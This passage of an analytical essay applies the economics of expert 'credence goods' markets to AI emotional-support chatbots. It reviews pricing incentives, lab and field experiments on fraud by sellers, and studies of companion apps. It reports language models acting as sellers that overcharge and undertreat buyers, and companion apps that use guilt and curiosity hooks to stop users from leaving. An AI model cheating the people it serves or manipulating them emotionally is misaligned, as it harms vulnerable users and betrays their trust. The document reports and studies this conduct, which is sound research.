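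| Price | Profit from a short course | Profit from a long course | How the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 a month | 12 | 60 | By prolonging |
| Single fee of 40 | 37 | 25 | By cutting short, unless it is liable |
| Fixed fee of 20 plus 3 a month | 20 | 20 | By neither |

With the monthly fee, the company earns an extra 48 from every short-course user who stays for five months. It could keep them that long without lying, by sending a friendly reminder whenever a user has been away for a few days and never mentioning that they might be ready to stop. Liability for insufficient support would not prevent this, because these users received more than enough.

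With the single fee, the company saves 12 whenever it ends a long course after one month. Liability would remove the incentive to stop early, and the single fee would then be the uniform price of the model. The fee would also give the company a reason to help people recover quickly, since it would not have to supply months of support they no longer need.

Competition makes the single fee harder to sustain. If half the users need the long course, the average cost is 9, and rivals would push the fee down towards that. A firm selling only one-month courses at 5 could then attract the users who need just one month, and firms still charging 9 would lose 6 on each remaining user.

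With the fixed fee plus 3 a month, the company earns the same markup of 20 from every user, because the monthly charge only covers that month's cost. The monthly charge has to stay close to that cost, though. If the cost fell to 1 a month, the company would earn 22 from a short course of support and 30 from a long one, so it would again gain by prolonging support.

The company would also earn 20 from people who sign up without needing support. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model excludes such people by assuming that every buyer has a problem worth treating. A fixed fee therefore shifts some of the company's incentive from keeping users to recruiting them, whether or not they need support.

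### Where AI support departs from the model

The seller in the model always knows what the buyer needs, while a chatbot has to guess from what the user types. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) extends the model to a seller whose diagnosis is sometimes wrong and who has to compensate the buyer if a cheap treatment fails. Equal markups then no longer keep a selfish seller honest. Only the cheap treatment carries a risk of having to pay compensation, so the seller supplies the expensive one to everybody.

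The laboratory version in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how this happens. The treatments cost the seller 20 and 60, and 40% of problems are major. A seller who supplies the cheap treatment for a major problem must pay 50 in compensation. In one condition the diagnosis is right 70% of the time, so a problem diagnosed as minor still has a 22% chance of being major, and supplying the cheap treatment costs the seller about 11 in compensation on average. At prices of 60 and 100, both markups are 40, but the cheap treatment earns only about 29 after compensation, so the seller ignores the diagnosis and supplies the expensive one.

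Lowering the expensive price to 80 fixes this. The expensive treatment then earns the seller 20. The cheap treatment earns 29 on average after a "minor" diagnosis but only about 10 after a "major" one, because the seller is much more likely to owe compensation. A selfish seller therefore supplies the cheap treatment after a "minor" diagnosis and the expensive one after a "major" diagnosis. In the experiment, sellers followed an accurate diagnosis somewhat more often than an unreliable one.

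In the invented example, this would mean setting the monthly part of the price slightly below cost and compensating users whose support falls short. With a fixed fee of 24 plus 2 a month, the company would earn 23 from a short course and 19 from a long one, before any compensation. This pricing may have another advantage. In Balafoutas and colleagues' model, when diagnosis takes effort, a selfish seller makes that effort only if the cheap treatment has the larger markup and the seller is penalized for failure. With equal markups and no penalty, a provider has no financial reason to find out what its users need.

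With the laboratory numbers, if the diagnosis is right less than about 65% of the time, the most efficient policy is to ignore it and give everyone the expensive treatment. For a chatbot unsure of users' needs, referring more people to a human professional would be a closer equivalent than offering more conversation. Overtreated buyers in the model lose only money, whereas users who talk to a chatbot for too long may also lose sleep and friends.

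Mistakes can also affect how much buyers trust honest and dishonest sellers. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models a market in which buyers can search for other sellers. In the model, errors in diagnosis increase overtreatment and undertreatment when few sellers are ethical, but reduce both when nearly all are, because buyers become warier of recommendations and the remaining opportunists have to be more truthful. Nobody has measured which of these markets AI support resembles.

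A user can open another chatbot within seconds, often free of charge, so a second opinion costs far less than the threshold at which a uniform price breaks down. Repeating a chatbot's diagnosis wastes little, but users may not move to the provider with the better diagnosis. Customers in Dulleck and colleagues' setting choose between sellers by comparing prices, whereas chatbot users also respond to flattery, as the sycophancy experiments showed. A provider whose chatbot tells users that they need a doctor may therefore lose them to one whose chatbot doesn't.

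Liability is also harder to apply when users leave early. If someone who needs five months of support quits after two, the provider may have failed them, or they may have lost interest.

**Needs that the product can change.** In the model, chance decides how serious the problem is, and the seller can't change it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a 1995 model by Curtis Taylor in which buyers affect their own needs. Owners who neglect a product make it more expensive to repair, and a fixed repair price gives them little reason to take care of it. With AI support, the seller can affect the need too. In the month-long British trial of warm and cold chatbots, for instance, the warm versions left people with a stronger wish for AI companionship.

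Prices that remove the gain from prolonging support also remove the gain from creating a need for it. In the invented example, a provider that turns a one-month need into a five-month need earns 48 more with the monthly fee, earns nothing more with the fixed fee plus 3 a month, and loses 12 with the single fee and liability. But liability requires someone to decide how much support the user needed, and after several months, using the product has partly shaped the user's own opinion on that.

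**One design for millions of users.** The model requires buyers to be similar, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is never strictly true in practice. The differences between buyers matter more when the seller can't treat each buyer separately. When a provider decides how often its chatbot should suggest ending a conversation, the same choice applies to people who are bored on a train and people in a crisis. If the provider charges by the month and keeps whichever version earns the most, it may overtreat many people without deciding to.

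One advantage of a shared design is that a provider can write down its goal and publish it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) considers an AI seller instructed to maximise the combined earnings of buyer and seller, using the same costs and values as Dulleck and colleagues. For a major problem, the expensive treatment adds 10 − 6 = 4 to combined earnings, while the cheap one reduces them by 2. For a minor problem, the cheap treatment adds 8 and the expensive one only 4. This seller therefore chooses the right treatment at any prices. If buyers can see its instructions, the market should work as though the seller were liable, with a price of 5.

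A provider of emotional support would find such instructions much harder to write. Erlei's sellers can add the buyer's gain to their own because both are amounts of money, but there is no agreed way to measure what a user gains from months of conversation. Users would also need to know that the provider really used the goal it published. Erlei suggests that some regulation may be needed to give buyers reason to believe such disclosures.

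## What experiments on expert markets found

In theory, either liability or verifiability should keep a selfish seller honest. Dulleck and colleagues tested both on students in 2011 and found that liability worked but verifiability had almost no effect. Other researchers have sent undercover customers to dentists, taxi drivers and repair shops, and two recent studies used language models as sellers. None of this work concerned emotional support, so it applies to companion apps and general assistants only by analogy.

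### The laboratory market

The 936 students played in groups of eight, four as buyers and four as sellers, and kept the same role for 16 rounds. Each round followed the steps of the model and used its costs and values. Students were paid for the points they earned, about 14 euros each on average.

The researchers switched four features on or off: liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and reputation, which here meant that buyers could recognise sellers they had met before. This gave 16 conditions, and each student took part in only one. The rules of the game, rather than a court or inspector, prevented a liable seller from supplying too little and a seller under verifiability from charging for a treatment they hadn't supplied.

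After each round, buyers saw how many points they had gained or lost. From this they could tell whether a treatment had failed, but not whether an expensive one had been necessary.

The table covers the four conditions with neither competition nor reputation. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved. A score of 0 means they did no better than if no one had traded, and 1 means every buyer traded and got the right treatment.

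| Safeguard | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Major problems undertreated | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.18 | 53% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 0.16 | 60% | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | 0.84 | Impossible | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | 0.81 | Impossible | 2.37 |

Theory predicts no trade without safeguards, but buyers traded 45% of the time. 27% of sellers supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although nothing stopped them from cheating. Many others cheated, and buyers earned less than the 1.6 they would have received by not trading. Buyers were slow to learn to stop trading. In the two conditions without liability, 57% traded again after a treatment that worked, and 32% did so after one that failed.

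Liability nearly doubled trade and more than quadrupled efficiency. Sellers still charged the higher price for 75% of the cheap treatments they supplied, but their two prices were usually close together, so this cost buyers little. Buyers paid more per treatment, 7.77 against 7.08 without safeguards, but the treatments worked, and buyers' profit more than doubled.

### Why verifiability failed

Verifiability keeps a selfish seller honest only if both treatments carry the same markup. Sellers posted such prices in about 4% of cases. In around 95% of cases, they set a larger markup on the cheap treatment, which gave them a reason to undertreat.

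The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because they split the gains evenly, provided the seller treats the buyer honestly. A buyer who pays 6 to have a minor problem fixed gains 4, and the seller, whose cost is 2, also gains 4. When the problem is major, each side gains 2. The seller therefore makes twice as much profit on the cheap treatment as on the expensive one.

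Equal markups might not have been enough to prevent overtreatment. The few sellers who posted them gave the expensive treatment to 40% of the buyers who needed only the cheap one. Their most common prices were 4 and 8, which earn the seller 2 from either treatment. At these prices, a buyer with a minor problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment but only 2 from the expensive one, so a seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can equalize their gains at no cost by overtreating. Dulleck and colleagues think such concerns about fairness explain much of the failure.

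The experiment suggests that whether a financially indifferent seller does the right thing depends on how they feel about the customer, though theory assumes that they will. Liability is more reliable because under it, even a resentful seller loses money by overtreating.

A provider of AI support could be indifferent in the same way. Even if it were paid the fixed fee plus 3 a month from the invented example, it might prolong support because high usage figures impress investors.

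### Reputation and competition

In the condition with no safeguards, reputation raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. But sellers still undertreated 56% of major problems, about the same share as without reputation, and buyers' average profit, at 0.75, was no higher. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that customers may become too trusting when they can recognise a seller.

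They contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on experience goods, where a similar kind of reputation had large effects. Buyers in those markets always discover bad quality. In a credence market, a seller who gives everybody the cheap treatment satisfies the half of buyers who have a minor problem, and so can build a decent reputation while cheating at every opportunity.

When buyers could compare four sellers' prices, sellers competed on price. Without safeguards, the average price paid fell from 7.08 to 5.35 and trade rose to 73%, but efficiency was 0.13, no higher than without competition. In a separate laboratory market, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, found that sellers cheated significantly more under price competition than when prices were fixed. Falling prices left sellers less scope to compete on quality.

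With liability, competition gave buyers nearly all the gains. Buyers earned 4.56 on average, while sellers earned 1.23, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market. The best result without liability was an efficiency of 0.46, reached by combining verifiability, competition and reputation. Even then, sellers undertreated 36% of major problems.

### Dentists, taxis and repair shops

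Students in a laboratory know they are playing a game. Undercover customers can instead observe sellers at work, but the researchers must know the right treatment beforehand.

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one man to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had slight decay between two teeth, but it had not spread beyond the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a tooth, and four dentists who helped with the study independently agreed that he needed no treatment. He took the same x-ray to every appointment and asked for a check-up.

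Fifty of the 180 dentists (27.8%) recommended at least one filling, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550). Each of them proposed one to six fillings, and together they named at least 13 different teeth. A second x-ray after the study showed that the decay had not advanced.

Dentists with few appointments booked recommended more unnecessary treatment. Each extra day's wait for an appointment reduced the chance of an unnecessary recommendation by more than a percentage point. The practice's price level and the number of dentists nearby made no significant difference. Gottschalk and colleagues explain that an idle dentist gains from any filling that earns even a small margin over its cost. A taxi driver with no passengers waiting and an AI provider with spare computing capacity have the same incentive.

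The researchers also varied what the patient wore and what he said. On half of his visits, he mentioned that he had uploaded his x-ray to a website where dentists give free advice, but this made no significant difference overall. On the other visits, he received fewer recommendations for unneeded treatment when he wore an expensive suit than when he wore cheap clothes.

Information helped more in an experiment in Chinese hospitals that Gottschalk and colleagues cite. Test patients with flu-like symptoms received antibiotics in 64% of visits, but in only 39% if they showed they knew about antibiotic misuse. The flu patients needed only a general fact, whereas the dental patient needed to know about his own tooth. People who use chatbots for support can likewise learn that chatbots tend to flatter, but they can't work out from this whether a quarrel was their fault.

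The dental study is strong evidence that many dentists recommend treatment a patient doesn't need, because all of them examined the same mouth. It is weaker evidence about their motives. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, class all 50 recommendations as fraudulent, but the spread across 13 teeth suggests that some dentists misread the x-ray, even though the four helpers thought the case left hardly any room for error. The researchers also didn't randomise waiting times, so dentists with short waits may have been worse dentists to begin with.

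The study couldn't measure undertreatment, because that would have meant leaving a patient without care he needed. Tests of chatbots can avoid this problem by using messages that a researcher writes as an imaginary person in crisis, so nobody goes untreated if the replies are bad.

Taxis make it easier to separate ignorance from other causes, because the best route is known. *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (2013) reports an experiment in Athens in which five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes. Some acted as locals and named a destination, while others said they didn't know the city and asked whether the driver knew the way. Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the route. Passengers who seemed not to know the local tariffs were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. How rich passengers looked made no difference.

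Drivers therefore cheated on whatever the passenger seemed unable to check. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged. Taxi rides provide little evidence about undertreatment, since almost every passenger arrives. They are also usually one-off encounters, while a companion app may talk to the same person every evening, and its provider may have more to lose if that person leaves.

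Researchers can give a car a known fault without hurting anyone, so they can test garages for undertreatment as well as overtreatment. Henry Schneider made undercover visits to mechanics and found that more than half of the repairs they carried out were unnecessary, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. He also found that some mechanics ignored urgent defects and some billed for parts and labour they hadn't provided. It is hard to tell from such visits whether the mechanics acted out of greed, incompetence or habit. In a laboratory experiment by Beck and others, professional mechanics supplied unnecessary treatments significantly more often than other participants, possibly because of rules of thumb they had learned at work.

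Sellers also tend to charge more when they believe a third party will pay. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter had computers repaired in Austria and told some shops that an insurer would cover the bill. Those shops mainly billed for more working time, and sometimes replaced parts that were fine. In a later experiment with Greek taxis, passengers who said their employer would reimburse them were about 13% more likely to pay too much. Both studies changed only what the seller heard about payment, so they isolate the effect of that information well.

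Employers and insurers also pay for some mental-health chatbots, but this is only loosely comparable to insurance for repairs. They usually negotiate one contract for many people and can look at usage across all of them, whereas the repair shops expected an insurer to pay a single bill without questioning it.

Advertising inside a chatbot conversation may be closer to a sales commission. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study in India in which undercover customers asked agents for advice on life insurance and, like chatbot users, received only words. The agents often recommended whatever paid them more commission, and in some tests as few as 5% of recommendations were suitable.

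In another field experiment on repairs, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found that online ratings improved outcomes for customers, while letting customers diagnose the fault themselves did not, according to Erlei's summary. This is the most encouraging field result, and it goes further than the laboratory work on reputation, where each buyer knew only their own history with a seller. A rating combines the experience of many customers, some of whom will have noticed something wrong.

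Reviews still contain only what customers can notice. A repair shop's customers can report the price and whether the computer now works, but people in the sycophancy experiments rated the flattering chatbot higher.

### Language models as sellers

Erlei ran the same kind of market with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) as the seller. The buyers were Americans recruited online, and real money depended on their choices. Erlei instructed Claude to maximise its own earnings, which went to a human participant.

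Without safeguards, between 44% and 50% of buyers were willing to deal with Claude, compared with 66% for a human seller. Their wariness was justified, because Claude always supplied the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one, whereas only 15% to 20% of human sellers overcharged. The market with human sellers achieved 61% of the highest possible income, and the markets with Claude achieved 37% or 38%. These figures include what people earn by not trading, so they aren't comparable with the 2011 efficiency scores. Under liability, about 78% of buyers traded whether the seller was human or Claude, and both markets reached roughly 84% of the maximum.

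Verifiability produced a worse result. In one version, Erlei gave Claude 300 buying decisions from the human market, and Claude then set prices of 4 and 8, which have equal markups. Buyers seem to have taken this as a sign of honesty, and 67% traded, about as many as with human sellers. Claude gave all of them the cheap treatment, although the expensive one would have earned it just as much. The assumption that an indifferent seller is honest failed completely for the buyers who had read the prices correctly.

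Erlei then let human sellers choose whether to let Claude set their prices and select treatments for them. Most did, and more did when they could choose Claude's instructions. A small majority of the sellers who chose instructions picked ones that gave some weight to the buyer's earnings.

The benefit of this depended on whether buyers could see the instructions. When the instructions were hidden and there were no safeguards, 53% of buyers picked a seller whose Claude was instructed to be purely selfish, probably because it offered lower prices, and 20% picked a seller whose Claude was instructed to maximise the combined earnings of buyer and seller. When Erlei showed buyers the instructions, these shares changed to 11% and 58%, and total income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum.

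Sellers would have little reason to disclose their instructions voluntarily. They earned the most, 1.9 on average, when Claude was selfish and buyers didn't know it. They earned 1.5 when they chose the instructions and buyers could see them. In a version where every Claude was selfish, telling buyers so reduced trade from 70% to 56%.

The experiment also avoided the hardest part of disclosure, because buyers knew that the instructions they saw were the real ones. Sellers didn't know that buyers would see their choice, so they weren't choosing a considerate Claude to attract buyers. In an ordinary market, every seller would want to display considerate instructions, whatever it actually used, and Erlei expects that buyers would then learn nothing from them.

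**Markets made up entirely of AI agents.** When Claude played both sides, all buyers traded if the seller was liable, and none did otherwise. Erlei and Meub repeated this with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, and added 16-round markets. In single-round markets without safeguards, buyers did not trade unless Erlei and Meub had instructed the sellers to maximise combined earnings. Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers began to trade, but the sellers kept cheating.

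The next table sets these sellers beside the students of 2011, in markets with competition but without safeguards or reputation.

| Seller | Major problems undertreated |
|---|---|
| Students | 73% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own earnings | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise combined earnings | 6% |

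A single sentence of instruction moved the rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero. But sellers instructed to maximise combined earnings often priced below cost and lost about 0.8 a round, which no company could sustain without a subsidy.

Reputation had no consistent effect. When sellers had no stated objective, buyers who could recognise them earned 184 per market over the 16 rounds, compared with 103 when they couldn't. When sellers were selfish, reputation cut buyers' earnings from 160 to 55, well below the 102 they would have earned by never trading. The buyers did little to punish sellers who had cheated them. Trade also became concentrated, with about three of the four buyers going to each seller who had any customers, compared with about one and a half among the students. Erlei and Meub didn't test disclosure, because buyers never saw the sellers' instructions.

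The finding that GPT-5.1 cheats by default may not carry over to emotional support. Even with no stated objective, the prompt told it to act as a participant in a game, find a strategy and plan ahead, which seems to encourage winning. A chatbot comforting someone after a breakup has no such prompt and usually has no information about what its provider earns from the conversation. Both models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently. The effect of the instructions is more likely to carry over, because a provider can change a model's objective, through training or its prompt, without users being able to tell.

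### What carries over to emotional support

In all of these laboratory markets, buyers saw a score that showed how the treatment had turned out. Buyers who lost points knew that the seller had supplied too little, and many of them then stopped trading. Chatbot users get no such score after a conversation, and their mood is a poor substitute for one.

The discouraging results are easier to apply to emotional support from AI than the encouraging ones. If reputation and competition did little against undertreatment when buyers could see their losses, they will probably do no better when buyers can't. The high efficiency under liability is harder to apply because the experiments' rules made undertreatment impossible, whereas a real court acts afterwards and needs proof. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a patient's pain is hard to prove or disprove to a court, although the patient feels it.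 Loneliness is no easier to prove. A written conversation records the chatbot's replies, so it should be easier to prove that the chatbot ignored a suicidal message than that it made someone lonelier.

Undercover tests have a similar limit. They worked for dentists and taxi drivers because researchers could check treatments against guidelines and routes against maps. Some requests for support also have a fairly clear right answer, such as urging a person in immediate danger to get help. But there is no clear right number of evenings a week for a widower to spend talking to Replika, so a researcher posing as one wouldn't know what to count as overtreatment.

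The low rate of overtreatment in the 2011 experiment is not good evidence that it will be rare in AI support. Overtreatment occurred in only 2% to 6% of cases in the four basic conditions, while more than a quarter of the dentists and nearly half of the taxi drivers oversupplied. Dulleck and colleagues give several reasons why their results differ from real medicine. The students set their own prices and rarely made the expensive treatment more profitable, their diagnoses were always right, and their buyers paid for their own treatment. Providers of AI support also set their own prices, but many earn more when people stay longer, whereas the students usually earned no more from the expensive treatment.

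Disclosure is the most promising of the AI results, but it also needs the most further testing. Erlei's buyers had only one sentence to read. A real provider's goals are spread across its training data, reward signals and instructions to the model, and most users would struggle to interpret these even if the provider published them all. Some users might also choose a chatbot that promises to point out when they are wrong, then switch to a more agreeable one once it does.

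## Overtreatment: when providers gain from more contact than users need

A researcher posing as a widower can't say how many evenings with Replika would be too many without defining "too many". AI emotional support becomes overtreatment when contact goes beyond what meets the user's need and the extra contact takes more from them in time, money or lost relationships than it gives them. Long use alone isn't overtreatment. In the mechanic's case, the driver got nothing from the unnecessary exhaust, so the whole extra cost was waste. Extra conversation usually gives some pleasure, which we have to weigh against what the person would otherwise have done with the evening.

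We also have to choose the right comparison. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by comparing a person's life with what it would be without the AI companion and with a more responsibly designed one. We need the second comparison to detect overtreatment. A woman who talks to an app for three hours a night may be happier than she would be with no app, but worse off than with an app that let her leave after one hour.

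### A widower, a student and a housebound woman

Suppose a widower talks to a companion app for an hour every night for a year. If the hour replaces television, he gives up almost nothing beyond the subscription fee, and the use isn't overtreatment. If it replaces evenings he used to spend at his brother's house, it may well be. The provider's logs look the same in both cases. Comfort can also remove a reason to change. Without the app, he might have grown restless after six months and joined a choir, but no one, including him, can observe what would have happened.

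A student whose chats with an AI character gradually replace her friends looks like a clearer case of overtreatment, since friendships from those years can last for decades and she would feel their loss long after the pleasure of the chats. But the young adults in AI relationships whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed described both gains and losses. Some said the relationship was like a drug they couldn't quit and had left them less interested in dating people. Others said it had given them the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. A student who turns down a bad boyfriend because of what she learned from an AI relationship has probably lost nothing. It is harder to assess a student who says she no longer misses her friends, because the chats may be the reason.

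A housebound woman with no family might talk to an AI companion for five hours a day. The hours don't take time from other relationships, so she is probably not overtreated unless she is losing sleep or spending money she needs. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, would object that loneliness like hers has social causes, and that companion firms sell a private remedy where public care has withdrawn. They may be right about the causes, but the firm didn't withdraw the care, and taking the app away would leave her with less support. A better companion might occasionally mention a telephone befriending service. Not mentioning one is a real failing, but it is closer to undertreatment.

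Whether users in these cases are overtreated depends partly on what makes a life good. The contented student is not overtreated if a good life is one that feels good to the person living it, but she is if friendship has value of its own, including the value of having someone who needs you. A questionnaire about her mood would not reveal that kind of overtreatment. We can avoid this disagreement when the effects are lost sleep, debt or failed exams, which nearly everyone considers harmful.

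For the rest, the least presumptuous standard is probably the person's own considered view of how they want to spend their evenings, which a provider could at least ask about. Knox and colleagues draw a similar distinction with the example of giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. This standard settles the widower's case if he wishes he saw more of his brother. It gives no answer if he has never thought about it, and it is least reliable for the student, whose considered view the product may have changed.

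### How a revenue target becomes a product

A company's chatbot can keep lonely people lonely without anyone at the company wanting that. Suppose a company tests two versions of its chatbot on 100,000 users each, keeps whichever brings more of them back the following week, and repeats this every month. Features that raise return visits will accumulate, including some that work by making it awkward to leave, even if no employee intended that effect. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement.

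Training on user approval can produce a similar result without any revenue target. Developers adjust models partly according to how people rate single replies or short conversations. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, the advantage of a warm manner was largest on the first day. A charity that trained its chatbot on first-day ratings would therefore make it too warm, just as a company would.

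It is less certain that remembering a user's life makes a chatbot harder to give up. When Kirk and colleagues randomised whether the model could draw on earlier conversations, memory made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found it. Memory moved them about 3 points on a 100-point scale towards seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool, compared with 14 points for a warm manner. The trial lasted a month, though, and two years of shared history may have a different effect, if only because users lose it when they switch apps.

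Friends move away and a course of therapy finishes, but an AI companion continues until the user ends it. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting their companions, and reports of companions whose replies expressed hurt or fear at the prospect. They also mention that some Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets from the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left home, so the child had no death to mourn. A companion app could offer a similar ending, but a provider that charges by the month has little reason to include one.

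### What happens when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the provider a chance to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chatbot logs, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

They then tested how six popular companion apps reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion, and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

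| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. About one in eight described physically holding the user back.

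On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Users can write characters on such platforms, so some of the possessive replies may come from characters written to be possessive lovers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Replika offers a single companion and 31% of its replies were manipulative.

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults each talked for 15 minutes to an AI companion that ran on GPT-4. They then sent a goodbye and received one of six randomly chosen replies, after which they could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

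| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. Enjoyment explained none of the extra time or messages. Curiosity explained much of the effect of hinting at one more thing to say, and anger explained some of the messages that the other manipulative replies drew. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three quarters of those users said again that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who told the needy companion that it had been "more than enough".

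The quit ratings in the last column are probably the most worrying result. The arm-grabbing and the pleading put people off, so a company that used them would risk losing customers. The hint at one more thing kept people longest, and they were no more inclined to quit than after a neutral farewell, although they did rate it as more manipulative. Competition would tend to weed out the crude tactics and leave this one in place. (The neutral reply was slightly colder in the second experiment than in the first, so the two columns don't compare exactly the same farewells.)

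An extra minute and a half is trivial on one evening. We don't know whether it adds up over a year, because nobody has tested the tactics on the same people night after night. A hint that works by arousing curiosity may lose its effect once users learn that the "one more thing" is never very interesting. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to an unfamiliar chatbot. In a third experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, but some users form attachments over months.

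### Heavier use and worse outcomes

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the largest randomised trial to measure daily use and loneliness together (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

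People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. They also socialised less with other people and reported more compulsive use. These results adjust for each person's initial loneliness, socialising and dependence, so they don't merely reflect lonelier people choosing to talk more. But Fang and colleagues didn't randomly assign how much time people spent with the chatbot. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have led someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to feel lonelier. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average across all the groups, but without a group that used no chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

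The randomised parts of the trial gave more mixed results. People using text spent 4.4 minutes a day with the chatbot, people with the neutral voice 5.6 minutes, and people with the expressive voice 6.2 minutes. Making the voice more expressive raised use by about 11%, less than switching from text to voice did. But at the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text, though these advantages faded among the heaviest users. A feature that increases use therefore doesn't necessarily make people worse off, at least at these levels of use. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, with a maximum of 28, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a companion for three hours a night.

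*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain so, and those who had used the app most intensively at the start were later more likely to use it for companionship and to share personal matters. Users who stayed strongly engaged reported lower wellbeing at the end, even after accounting for their wellbeing at the start.

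Time spent with other people accounted for most of this link. People who used the app one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each additional standard deviation of that time was associated with about 0.14 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a tiny indirect effect of about 0.02. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey. For example, a person whose friends have moved away may turn to Character.AI because they are seeing fewer people.

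Nearly two thirds of the original group didn't return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Heavy users were especially likely to be missing, so the study may have lost some of the people whose answers mattered most. By the second survey, 108 people had stopped using the chatbots, which shows that many users leave on their own.

A randomized experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the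 gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group's mood and general wellbeing did not improve significantly.

Very few of these people used AI for emotional support. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some who gave it up said they asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. These small exchanges are a kind of company, and an assistant can displace them even if it isn't designed to act as a friend.

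How much time people had spent on AI each day made no difference to how much they gained from stopping, which counts against the simple idea that heavier use does more harm. People who had held their accounts for longer did gain more. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to make them more sociable. The sample left out people who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, who are probably the most attached. The trial is good evidence that AI use displaces some human contact, but weaker evidence about companion apps.

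Kirk and colleagues found that after a month of personal conversations with an AI, people's emotional health was no different from that of a separate group who talked to it only once. After a month of conversations about politics, it was slightly better. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation groups, but the result is consistent with the idea that talking about feelings every day does little direct damage and mostly wastes time that could have been better spent.

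### The case for letting people talk

The most direct reply to the concern about overtreatment is that AI companions help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and three co-authors measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to an AI companion, first in a single session and then for 15 minutes a day over a week. Loneliness fell, and in another experiment they traced the benefit largely to people feeling heard.

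These results are consistent with the findings on heavy use, because a person can get relief each evening and still have fewer friends a year later. A test of fifteen minutes a day for a week can show whether support works, but overtreatment concerns the effect of additional use, such as a third hour in a day.

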